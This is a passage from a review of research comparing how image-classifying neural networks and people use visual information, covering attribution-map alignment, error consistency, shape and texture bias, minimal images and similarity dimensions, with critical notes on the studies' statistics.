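2. They used each of 12 attribution methods to map the reference network, kept between 1% and 50% of the pixels, and replaced the rest with grey.
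3. They gave the same masked pictures to both networks and correlated their accuracy picture by picture.
4. They checked whether the methods that gave the two networks more similar maps also gave higher correlations in step 3.

For most networks they did. With ResNet-50 as the target, the correlation between the two rankings of methods was 0.70. But the researchers tried 12 mask sizes and reported the highest correlation for each network. A rank correlation between two unrelated lists of 12 methods has a standard deviation of about 0.30, so the best of 12 independent attempts would average about 0.49 by chance. The mask sizes weren't independent, so the chance average here is probably lower, but 0.70 is still weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if the researchers had tried only one mask size.

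They then ranked the attribution methods by the average correlation in step 3. SmoothGrad applied to the plain gradient was best, at 0.73, guided backpropagation came fifth, and deconvolution was worst, at 0.66. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution are closely related methods that both discard negative signals on the way back through the network, so this family didn't have the clear advantage that it had in the comparison by Langlois and colleagues. But the range of scores is narrow, and the ranking measures agreement between networks, not agreement with people.

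The ranking also has a weakness, because a method could do well in step 3 just by revealing the conspicuous parts of every picture. An edge detector would produce the same map for every network, so the two networks' explanations would count as identical in step 4 even though the map reflected neither of them. The sanity checks showed that the picture itself can dominate a map when the gradient is multiplied by the input and the signs of the scores are removed. Three of the four methods ranked above guided backpropagation do this multiplication, and the researchers removed the signs before making the masks.

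Muzellec and colleagues used MAPS to choose a network and a method for an experiment with 56 people. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had the pattern of accuracy closest to people's, and SmoothGrad ranked highest among the methods. The experiment used 40 photographs from ten categories, such as bears, chairs and planes. Participants saw a masked picture and then a blank screen, each for 100 milliseconds, before choosing between the correct object and one other.

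For comparison, other participants saw the object cut out by hand on a grey background, or masks made from Bubbles data. Consistency in the table is the correlation between people's accuracy on the masked and whole pictures:

| What people could see | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Areas from Bubbles, at one mask size | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Pixels from ConvNeXt and SmoothGrad, lowest values across mask sizes | 0.84 | 0.40 |

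People were highly accurate when they saw only the object, but which pictures they found easy changed. Noise probably doesn't fully explain this change, because the researchers report a reliability above 0.8 for every set of human data. The background probably helped people with some pictures and hindered them with others. If so, a map that matches an object's outline isn't necessarily a good map of what people use.

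People were more accurate with the ConvNeXt masks than with the Bubbles masks at all six mask sizes. The paper reports that consistency was better too, but the difference wasn't statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.07 in a one-sided test). At its lowest, consistency with the ConvNeXt masks was about the same as with the object alone. The tests also treated the six mask sizes as separate observations, although all six used the same 40 pictures, so they give little evidence of how the results would generalise to other pictures.

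MAPS is clearly more practical than Bubbles. Making the Bubbles masks took about 36,000 trials for 40 pictures, while the ConvNeXt masks needed no human trials beyond those with whole pictures.

The researchers also asked whether a network could replace the people who viewed masked pictures. They correlated ConvNeXt's accuracy on its own masked pictures with people's accuracy on whole pictures, and the correlation did not differ significantly from the Bubbles result (p = 0.684). Six mask sizes are too few to show that the two are equally good. They also report that SmoothGrad did significantly better than deconvolution (t(5) = 1.888, p = 0.009). But that t value gives a p of about 0.06 in a one-sided test and 0.12 in a two-sided one, so this difference is not well established.

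Two macaques did the same task with whole pictures. Of the networks tested, a self-supervised ResNet-50 best matched their pattern of accuracy. When the researchers masked the pictures for this network, its accuracy matched the monkeys' pattern better with SmoothGrad masks than with deconvolution masks (p = 0.019). The correlation with SmoothGrad was close to the 0.79 correlation between monkeys and people.

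The researchers also recorded activity in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area important for recognising objects. They used the network's internal values for masked pictures to predict how the neurons responded to whole pictures. SmoothGrad again did better than deconvolution (p = 0.017).

These results are evidence that SmoothGrad masks preserve whatever makes the network's behaviour resemble a monkey's. They are weaker evidence that monkeys rely on the same pixels, because the monkeys never had to recognise anything from the masked pictures. The human experiment is more direct, since people saw only the selected pixels. But, like the experiment in which Langlois and colleagues showed people masked pictures, it can't show that the network relies on those pixels.

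The main text and methods of MAPS do not describe masks from an untrained ConvNeXt, an image-only saliency model or a different picture. Deconvolution was a partial control, because its masks came from the same network and pictures. If masks from an untrained ConvNeXt had preserved people's accuracy and consistency equally well, the trained network's success would not be evidence that it had learned to use the same information as people.

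### Scoring nearly 200 networks

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan made a much larger comparison in *Explanation Alignment*, using existing annotations instead of measurements of people. They scored 195 ImageNet classifiers by how well their attribution maps matched the boxes annotators had drawn around objects, and averaged two scores over the whole validation set. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the area the map and the box share, divided by the area at least one of them covers. The *pointing game* only checks whether the highest point on the map falls inside the box.

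Neither IoU nor the pointing game shows whether a network uses the parts of an object that people use. Suppose the box around a dog covers 40% of a picture. A map that marks the entire picture has an IoU of 0.4, while a map that marks only the dog's face, which covers 5% of the picture, has an IoU of 0.05 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 0.13. In the pointing game, a point on the dog's face would count as a hit, but so would a point on its back. On many ImageNet pictures, so would a point in the middle of the frame.

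The attribution method had a large effect here too. Networks' average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with the plain gradient and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which the researchers could apply to 150 of the networks. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks with the plain gradient, but Bang and colleagues warn against comparing the two, because a transformer's gradient maps tend to consist of rectangular patches. The choice between IoU and the pointing game mattered much less, because they ranked the networks similarly (a correlation of 0.90). Alignment also did not predict how well a network's features transferred to CIFAR-100 when the network had one example of each category to learn from.

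The method worked well when the researchers planted a misleading cue. They added a small coloured square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits and trained two networks, one on pictures where the colour always indicated the digit and the other on pictures where it was random. Both were at least 98% accurate on test pictures where the colour indicated the digit. But the highest point on the first network's gradient map fell on the digit in only 4.8% of pictures and on the square in 93.7%, while the second network's fell on the digit in 69.9%. When the researchers made the colours random, the first network's accuracy dropped to 46.1%, which confirmed that it had relied on them.

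Human comparisons usually lack this kind of evidence. The two networks had the same architecture and were given nearly the same pictures, so the difference between their maps must have come from what they had learned. The drop in accuracy confirmed, independently of the maps, that the first network relied on the colour. The test was easy in one respect, because the cue was well away from the digit.

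Cues on the object itself are harder to assess. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of a network to recognise smiles in photographs of faces, and all three were 92% to 93% accurate. According to Grad-CAM, the most important point was on the mouth in 84% of pictures for one copy, 0.2% for another and 39% for the third. The second copy's maps pointed mostly to the nose. Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, so a point on the nose may be only one cell away from the mouth, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. When the researchers used all the facial skin as the human standard instead of the mouth, all three copies scored above 99%.

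## Are more accurate networks more like people?

Image classifiers became much more accurate in the decade after 2012. For a while they also became better models of vision, in that more accurate networks tended to better predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. Fel and colleagues tested whether more accurate networks also rely on the same parts of an image as people. They found that beyond a certain level of accuracy, the more accurate a network was, the less the parts it relied on matched those people use.

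The researchers compared 84 networks with the ClickMe maps, in which players painted the parts of photographs they thought most informative. The networks included old and new convolutional networks, ten vision transformers and 13 networks trained to resist noise or adversarial changes. They computed plain gradient maps for each network and scored them against the human ceiling of 0.66.

DenseNet121 had the highest alignment score, 38%. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as BagNet-33, which was 63% accurate. Of the 84 networks, 42 scored higher than the average human map, the control for centre bias. People mostly chose parts of the object, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks' maps included more of the surroundings.

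Fel and colleagues call this a trade-off and illustrate it with a frontier through the networks that no other network beat on both accuracy and alignment. Such a frontier always slopes downwards from the best-aligned network to the most accurate one, and would have done so even if the 84 alignment scores had been random. The evidence for a decline comes instead from the networks more accurate than DenseNet121, whose alignment scores tended to fall as accuracy rose. The paper describes this pattern from its plot and doesn't give a correlation.

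### Two more comparisons with people

The ClickMe maps might have been unusual because VGG16 was the student. Fel and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with Clicktionary, in which both players were people, using 200 pictures that were not in ClickMe. They found a similar trade-off, and the networks' scores on the two datasets correlated at 0.77, so VGG16's influence on the ClickMe maps is unlikely to explain the result. But both comparisons used gradients for the networks, so a fault in the gradients would have affected both.

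Their third comparison tested, without using gradients, how much of the important part of a picture people and networks need to make a decision. The researchers recruited 199 people online and showed them greyscale versions of the Clicktionary pictures, half of animals and half of vehicles. Each picture showed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had marked. The researchers grew the visible region outwards from the most important pixel, favouring other important pixels, and always centred it in the frame. They filled the rest with noise made by scrambling the picture. People saw the picture for 400 milliseconds and had 550 milliseconds in total to decide whether it showed an animal.

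The networks classified the same pictures. The researchers counted a network's answer as "animal" if its top choice among the thousand ImageNet categories was an animal. Because the time limit kept people from perfect accuracy, they compared each observer's accuracy on partly hidden pictures with its own accuracy on intact ones:

share of performance kept = accuracy with part of the picture ÷ accuracy with the intact picture

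Suppose a person gets 90% right with intact pictures and 81% with only a tenth of the important pixels visible, while a network gets 98% and 69%. The person has kept 90% of their performance and the network about 70%, so the network needs more of the picture. A standard vision transformer differed from people in this way in the experiment. Fel and colleagues again found that, across all the networks, more accurate ones tended to be less like people.

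This is the paper's best evidence that the trade-off doesn't come only from noisy gradients. However, the network closest to people was BagNet-33, which, unlike people, ignores how the parts of a picture are arranged. As more of a picture appears, two observers can therefore gain accuracy at the same rate even though they combine what they see in very different ways. Some of the networks may also have done badly because the scrambled background was unlike anything in their training data.

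Networks that did well on one comparison didn't always do well on another. Scores in the speeded experiment correlated with scores on ClickMe (0.51), so the gradient maps seem to contain some information about how networks behave. But the correlation with Clicktionary scores was only 0.21 and not statistically significant, even though the researchers had used the Clicktionary maps to decide what to reveal.

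### Different regions or noisier gradients?

A newer network could score lower because it relies on different parts of the picture, or because its gradient is a worse guide to the parts it relies on. Random noise in a map lowers its correlation with any other map:

measured correlation = noise-free correlation × √(share of the map's variation that is not noise)

ConvNeXt's score was 22 ÷ 38 ≈ 0.58 times DenseNet121's. Noise could explain the whole gap if the two networks' noise-free maps matched people equally well and signal's share of the total variation were about a third as large in ConvNeXt's maps as in DenseNet121's (0.58² ≈ 0.34). Squaring the ratio is only approximate for rank correlations. Fel and colleagues didn't measure these shares.

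They checked whether fine-grained noise was responsible by shrinking the maps 4-fold and 16-fold and recalculating the scores. The trade-off remained, and they concluded that simple smoothing is not enough to remove it. If shrinking a map 16-fold in each direction averages its pixels, each new value combines 256 old ones, and noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel falls to a sixteenth of its original size. Such noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the trade-off.

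Shrinking a map can't correct errors that cover larger areas, though. In the BlockMNIST test, gradients highlighted an entire square that contained no useful information, and a smaller version of the map would highlight it too. If this kind of leakage is worse in newer networks, they would score lower at every resolution. The rectangular patches that Bang and colleagues warn about in transformers' gradient maps could cause the same problem.

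Fel and colleagues also tried a different kind of map on one network, a vision transformer. It scored 28.7% with gradients, but its attention rollout had a correlation of 0.393 with the ClickMe maps. That is higher than DenseNet121's best score with gradients, whether or not the figure already allows for the human ceiling. The choice of map can therefore move a network from well below the top gradient score to above it. This doesn't show that the transformer uses more human-like evidence than DenseNet121, because rollout maps are coarse and don't depend on the class.

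Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, repeated the ClickMe comparison with a large public library of networks and smoothed gradients instead of raw ones. Alignment rose with accuracy up to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, then dropped steeply. Training data and training method helped to predict alignment among the less accurate networks, but not among the more accurate ones. Linsley and Serre had also worked on the 2022 study, so this is not an independent replication, but the smoothed gradients make pixel-level noise an even less likely explanation for the drop.

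*Sparks of Explainability* links robustness to maps that resemble human ones, so the ResNet-50 at the peak may score well because adversarial training gives it clearer gradients. Researchers could test this by hiding the ClickMe regions from many networks and checking whether the more accurate ones lose less accuracy. The speeded experiment was similar, but it had no condition that revealed equally large regions people considered unimportant.

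### Why agreement in behaviour can rise

Muzellec and colleagues found the opposite trend when they compared behaviour. They tested 11 networks on 1,280 pictures from ten categories and calculated how closely each network's accuracy on individual pictures followed people's. The more accurate networks agreed with people more, with a rank correlation of 0.90. With so few networks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.97, but it is clearly positive.

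The conflict is clearest for ConvNeXt. It matched people's behaviour best in this study, with 91% accuracy and a correlation of 0.53 with people's accuracy picture by picture. Yet a ConvNeXt had scored only 22% on ClickMe. The two versions differed, because Muzellec and colleagues had adapted theirs to the ten categories.

Both results can be true because an alignment score compares which parts of a picture matter, while the behavioural score compares which pictures are hard. A small, dark or half-hidden dog is difficult to recognise whether an observer relies on its face or its coat. An accurate network fails mostly on difficult pictures like this, as people do. A weak network also fails on many pictures that people find easy, which lowers its agreement with them. A network's mistakes can therefore become more like people's as its accuracy improves, even if it relies on different parts of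 the picture.

The raw gradient may also have contributed to the conflict. In the masking experiment, people did well with the pixels that ConvNeXt's smoothed gradients selected, which suggests that its ClickMe score of 22% is a poor measure of how useful its maps are to people.

Once networks become more accurate than people, agreement in their mistakes has to fall at some point. Researchers often measure this agreement with *error consistency*, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

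κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person gets 80% of pictures right and a network gets 95%. Even if every picture the network gets wrong is one the person also gets wrong, they disagree on 15% of the pictures, so the observed agreement is 0.85. The expected agreement is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77. The highest possible κ is then (0.85 − 0.77) ÷ (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.35. The same calculation for other networks gives:

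| Network's accuracy | Highest possible κ with a person who is 80% accurate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.08 |

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that high accuracy conflicts with error consistency. A network that makes almost no mistakes can't share many of people's mistakes, whatever image features it uses.

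The researchers also found that test conditions can make a network look less human. A large version of CLIP had an error consistency of 0.28 with people. When they blurred the pictures before giving them to the same network, this rose to 0.37, which roughly halved the gap between its agreement with people and people's agreement with one another. People had seen each picture for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly to make much use of fine detail, while the network had received all of it. Some of the apparent difference in strategy may therefore come from this difference in available detail.

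### Does the trend hold for newer networks?

The decline in map agreement still holds under the original test conditions, in which researchers compared gradient maps from ImageNet classifiers with human maps from games. Christian and colleagues cited it as an established result in 2026. But the main evidence comes from one research group, and there is no comparable test of the largest current models.

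Newer designs make such a test harder. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) applied the ClickMe protocol to classifiers built on top of a pretrained network that compresses pictures. The researchers didn't want gradients through the pretrained part to dominate the maps, so they measured sensitivity to changes in the compressed version of the picture instead. This is reasonable, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those of the 84 earlier networks.

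Attention weights aren't an easy substitute. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) found that several models that answer questions about pictures concentrated their attention along the borders, while the regions that people marked as important were mostly near the centre. The patch with the most attention usually fell outside the marked region. This mismatch may have little to do with the evidence behind an answer, since some border patches seem to get a lot of attention whatever the picture shows.

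Current models can also behave more like people than their internal maps suggest. Zhang tested two models and found that the points they listed matched people's gaze better than their attention weights did. When the goal changed, the models also shifted these points much as people shift their gaze. Zhang subtracted the map for viewing without a target from the map for searching, once for people and once for each model. In most scenes, the model's difference map correlated positively with people's.

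In the broadest recent test of behaviour, *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 models, including commercial ones, 80 silhouettes of objects and compared their mistakes with those of ten people. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these matched the error consistency between people. The median for the other 30 was 78% of that level. Across all 45 models, accuracy and error consistency had a rank correlation of 0.38, so more accurate models tended to make somewhat more human-like errors, but accuracy was a poor predictor of how human-like any one model's errors were.

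Athreya and Malladi correctly note that accuracy doesn't determine error consistency, and argue that the measure therefore didn't create this gap. But accuracy does limit error consistency, as the table above shows, so some of the 30 models may have fallen short partly because they made too few mistakes. The four that reached the ceiling, led by Claude Opus 4.6, show that a model can be more accurate than people and still tend to fail on the same pictures. Silhouettes contain no colour, texture or background, so the result may not apply to photographs.

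Linsley and colleagues argue more broadly in their 2025 paper that more accurate networks are also becoming worse models of the primate brain. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, up to an accuracy of about 70%. Above that level, more accurate networks did worse. The researchers found a similar reversal with recordings made while monkeys looked at different places in the same picture. They tested about 370 networks, of which 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' activity no better than a small network from 2019.

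No formal reply seems to have appeared, but two studies from another group give a different picture. Publicly available networks differ in many ways at once, so Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying their size and the amount of training data. As they used more computing power, the match with brain recordings levelled off instead of falling. The match with behaviour kept improving, and they fitted a curve to it:

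behavioural match = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

C is the computing power used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The curve approaches a perfect score of 1 slowly. Halving the remaining gap would take 2^(1 ÷ 0.06), or about 100,000, times as much computing power, so the curve gives little reason to expect a perfect match in practice.

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the comparison to eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. Among networks at least 40% accurate, the more accurate ones still matched the brain better, with a correlation of 0.67 for networks trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on Ecoset, a collection of images of everyday objects. This doesn't directly contradict Linsley and colleagues, because their reversal began at about 70% accuracy on one benchmark, and a large improvement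 between 40% and 70% could hide a small decline after that. But much larger networks, including CLIP and the self-supervised DINOv3, matched the brain about as well, which fits a plateau better than a steep fall.

Another measure does show a decline. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared decisions read out from networks with decisions read out from monkeys' visual neurons. Across 43 networks, this similarity correlated at −0.70 with ImageNet accuracy. Whether accurate networks are becoming less like the brain or have only stopped becoming more like it therefore depends on the measure. We can't tell from either result which parts of a picture the networks use, because a network can predict neural activity well from features that contribute little to its own label.

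## Do networks and people use the same kind of visual information?

Even if a person and a network have matching importance maps, the person may use a patch of a cat's back for its outline while the network uses it for its fur. Researchers test for such differences by changing the information in a picture instead of hiding part of it.

### Pictures with two right answers

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tested people and four convolutional networks on pictures that lacked some kinds of information. Both groups recognised almost all the objects in greyscale. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider for pictures reduced to their edges. But networks trained on photographs tend to do badly on images that don't look like photographs, so these results alone couldn't show that the networks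 relied on texture.

The researchers therefore built *cue-conflict* pictures, in which the shape belongs to one category and the texture to another:

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, from 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures from the same categories. All four networks classified every one of these correctly.
2. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 combinations, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.
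3. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture.
4. The networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers grouped their thousand ImageNet categories into the same 16.

The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

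| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The formula leaves out all other answers, so a network that gives 40 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 50 wrong ones has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that gives 80 shape answers and 20 texture answers. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

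They then showed that the same architecture could learn a different preference from different training data. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A BagNet that uses only squares 9 pixels wide had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When it was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, that figure was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures reached 79.0% on them, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. It was also more accurate under most kinds of distortion, though not blurring.

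### What else a texture contains

Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict pictures don't separate the cues properly. Besides filling the background, the borrowed textures contain colours and pieces of outline. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives further examples, marking contours that came from the picture meant to supply only texture. For many man-made objects, the "texture" was many of the objects together, such as bottles side by side. A network that recognised one of those bottles by its outline would have counted as choosing texture.

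The human experiment also had a problem, because the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which could have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

Doshi and colleagues tested the complaint about the background by removing the texture from everything outside the object. This raised the shape bias of ordinary networks by about as much as training on repainted pictures did. It should have made little difference if the score measured how well a network represents shape, so some of the networks' apparent preference for texture must come from how much of the picture the texture covered.

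### Removing one kind of information at a time

Burgert and colleagues dropped the conflict altogether. They took 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, and made four altered versions of each:

- For *global shape*, they cut the picture into a grid of 3 × 3 squares and shuffled them.
- For *local shape*, they did the same with a grid of 6 × 6.
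- For *texture*, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges.
- For *colour*, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of written names. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, so a low number means the observer relied heavily on what the alteration removed.

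| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
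| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept little more than a quarter of its accuracy when the squares were shuffled. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have kept most of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, and are not inherently biased towards texture.

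The columns aren't quite comparable, though. By the paper's measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52% of a picture's texture, while the finer shuffle left only about 18% of its shape. So the loss from shuffling is larger partly because shuffling removes more shape than the filter removes texture. Shuffling also adds hard edges between the squares, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

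Comparing observers within a column is safer, because they all saw the same pictures. When texture was smoothed away, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. That network may not have relied mainly on texture, but it depended on texture far more than people did, so this part of the original claim still holds.

### Why the two experiments can disagree

A cue-conflict experiment measures which cue an observer follows when two cues point to different answers, while a suppression experiment measures how much accuracy an observer loses when one cue is removed. The two can give very different results for the same network. Suppose a network gives a category 3 points for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape, then picks the category with the most points. A cat with an elephant's skin gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so the network always chooses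 texture and has a shape bias of zero. An ordinary cat gets 5 points for "cat". It still gets 2 without its texture and 3 without its shape, while every other category gets none. The network is right in all three cases, so a suppression experiment would show no reliance on either cue.

Occlusion has the same limitation, which Burgert and colleagues addressed by removing two cues together when testing networks trained on several collections of photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to zero when only colour remained. This supports their view that shape is the more useful cue to these networks. The 22.1% for ResNet-50 is therefore best read as a preference when cues conflict, measured with pictures that favoured texture.

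The features a network relies on also depend on its training images. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on medical images, removing colour usually reduced performance severely. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture, perhaps because fields and housing estates are recognisable by their repeated patterns.

### Where newer networks stand

In the suppression experiment, CLIP came closest to people overall, and its loss from the finer shuffle was almost the same as theirs. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning to match pictures with text encourages this similarity. But CLIP was also trained on different pictures from the other networks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of language. Architecture seems to matter less than people once thought, since an ordinary vision transformer did about as well as a ResNet-50 with modern training. EfficientNet's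 24.0% shows that better training isn't always enough.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested the effect of language more directly, using cue-conflict versions of TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Standard vision networks still classified images mostly by texture, while networks trained with guidance from language relied markedly more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift from training modelled on how human vision develops. It gives the median shape bias across categories, whereas other papers often pool all the images, so percentages from different papers may not be directly comparable.

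Many large models can now recognize objects from their outlines alone. On the silhouettes that Athreya and Malladi used in 2026, most models were more accurate than people, whereas the networks of 2018 had been much less accurate than people on such pictures. The silhouettes contained no conflicting texture, so a model could do well on them and still choose texture over shape when the two disagree.

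### The smallest piece people can recognise

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for essential details by cutting pictures down until people could barely recognise them, whereas filters and style transfer alter the whole picture. They started with ten greyscale photographs, each of a different kind of object. They made five reduced versions of every patch, four by cropping towards a corner and one by lowering the resolution. Each reduction was 20%, according to *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), a critique of such comparisons.

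If at least half of the viewers recognised a patch, new viewers saw its five reductions. The search ended at a *minimal recognisable configuration*, a patch that at least half of viewers recognised when fewer than half recognised any of its reductions. About 14,000 people judged 3,553 patches online. Each person saw only one patch from any photograph, because seeing a larger piece would have revealed what a smaller one showed.

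Recognition fell sharply at the end of the search. The share of people who recognised the object dropped by an average of 57 percentage points between a minimal patch and the least recognised of its five reductions, for example from 80% to 23%. Losing the same detail from a complete photograph would hardly matter, because other parts of the object provide the same information.

Ullman and colleagues then gave the patches to five computer models, including a deep convolutional network. The models recognised minimal patches less well than people and showed no comparable drop in recognition. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* reports the drop on the same patches as 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the machines. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked.

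The comparison was flawed because people's answers determined which patches it used. Suppose a photograph shrinks in ten steps, and people stop recognising it between steps 6 and 7, while a network stops between steps 3 and 4. Testing only steps 6 and 7 would show a large drop in recognition for people and none for the network, and testing only steps 3 and 4 would show the reverse.

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for small changes to an image region that make networks fail to recognize it. They found that such sharp drops in recognition are common in deep networks and much more prominent than in people. In many cases a network classified one region correctly and another incorrectly although the two differed by a single row or column of pixels. These regions were often larger than the average human minimal image. Networks and people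 are therefore both sensitive to small changes, but people can recognize objects from less of the picture and depend on different details.

The size of a drop in recognition depends on how it is defined. Suppose 90% of observers recognise a patch, and its five reduced versions are recognised by 45%, 40%, 35%, 30% and 20%. Ullman and colleagues would subtract the lowest figure and report a gap of 0.70. The 2020 critique, which ran its own search with a network, subtracts the highest and would report 0.45.

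Later work also used minimal patches to measure the size of a network's features. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* trained networks on sketches, which have little or no texture. Letting a network combine information over areas larger than 47 × 47 pixels improved its performance only slightly, so the features it needed covered at most about 4–5% of the picture. This fits the finding that convolutional networks depend on local shape. Without texture, the networks learned relations between nearby lines, but mostly not the outline of the whole object.

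People may also need time to recognize such fragments. Ullman and colleagues gave viewers no time limit, and they suspect that the brain first guesses a category and then checks the details against it. A later paper by Benoni, Harari and Ullman reports that recognition of minimal images can keep developing for seconds. An ordinary classifier processes a picture in a single pass from first layer to last, so part of people's advantage may come from how they process the fragment rather than which details they use.

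### What makes two objects seem alike

Shape, texture and colour are all visual. People also know that strawberries are food and that hammers are tools, and this kind of knowledge could influence how they see objects. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the properties behind people's and networks' judgements of similarity. They used 4.7 million judgements in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. For VGG-16, they took the values in the layer before the last, multiplied the values for each pair of pictures together and added up the products:

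similarity of i and j = zᵢ · zⱼ

The two most similar pictures are paired, and the third is the odd one out. Suppose the network gave each picture only two values, one for redness and one for being food, with (3, 0) for a fire engine, (3, 2) for a strawberry and (0, 2) for a banana. The similarity would be 9 between the fire engine and the strawberry and 4 between the strawberry and the banana, so the banana would be the odd one out. If redness counted for a third as much, with values of 1 instead of 3, the first similarity would fall to 1 and the fire engine would be the odd one out.

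The researchers used 20 million such choices by the network to work out a short list of dimensions that predicted its answers, and did the same separately with the human choices. The human list had 68 dimensions and VGG-16's had 70. Two raters, who didn't know which list each dimension came from, labelled each one as semantic, visual, mixed or unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, such as "food-related", and only a few were mixed. For VGG-16, visual and mixed dimensions, such as "round" or "green and organic", outweighed the semantic ones. The raters labelled about 7% of the human dimensions and 9% of the network's as unclear. An analysis based on text descriptions instead of raters showed the same pattern.

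The difference was larger when the researchers looked at which dimension mattered most for each of 10 million choices. Semantic dimensions became even more dominant for people, while visual and mixed ones mattered more for VGG-16. People and the network often made the same choice based on different dimensions.

Overall, human and network similarities correlated at 0.55. The best-matching pairs of dimensions reached 0.80, but even those pairs differed. One of the network's dimensions seemed to stand for animals, but it had low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh. Grad-CAM maps and computer-generated pictures had misleadingly made the network's dimensions look consistent and meaningful, and only the direct comparison with people revealed the exceptions.

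The result probably overstates the difference in ordinary recognition. People choosing the odd one out of three objects have good reason to think about what the objects are for, which they don't need to do to name them. Mahner and colleagues accept that people may also use a mainly visual strategy to recognise objects. However, the visual bias appeared in all four of the other networks they tested as well as in VGG-16, though it was smaller in CLIP.

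*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* extended this kind of analysis to 162 models. Dimensions that recur in many models were more conceptual than those specific to one model, which were more visual. The shared half of a model's dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices with 42% accuracy and the other half with 37%, where guessing would give 33%. The shared dimensions are therefore somewhat closer to human judgement, but neither half predicts individual choices well. Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025) describes AligNet, which fine-tunes vision models on the structure of human similarity judgements and improved their agreement with people by up to 93.5%.

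### From similarity back to places in the picture

These dimensions describe whole objects. Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024), in *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, traced similarity judgements back to regions of the picture. They used 720 pictures in six groups, such as animals, vegetables and furniture, and the 512 channels in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. Each channel gets an *alignment importance score*:

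scoreₖ = ρ(Z, H) − ρ(Z without channel k, H)

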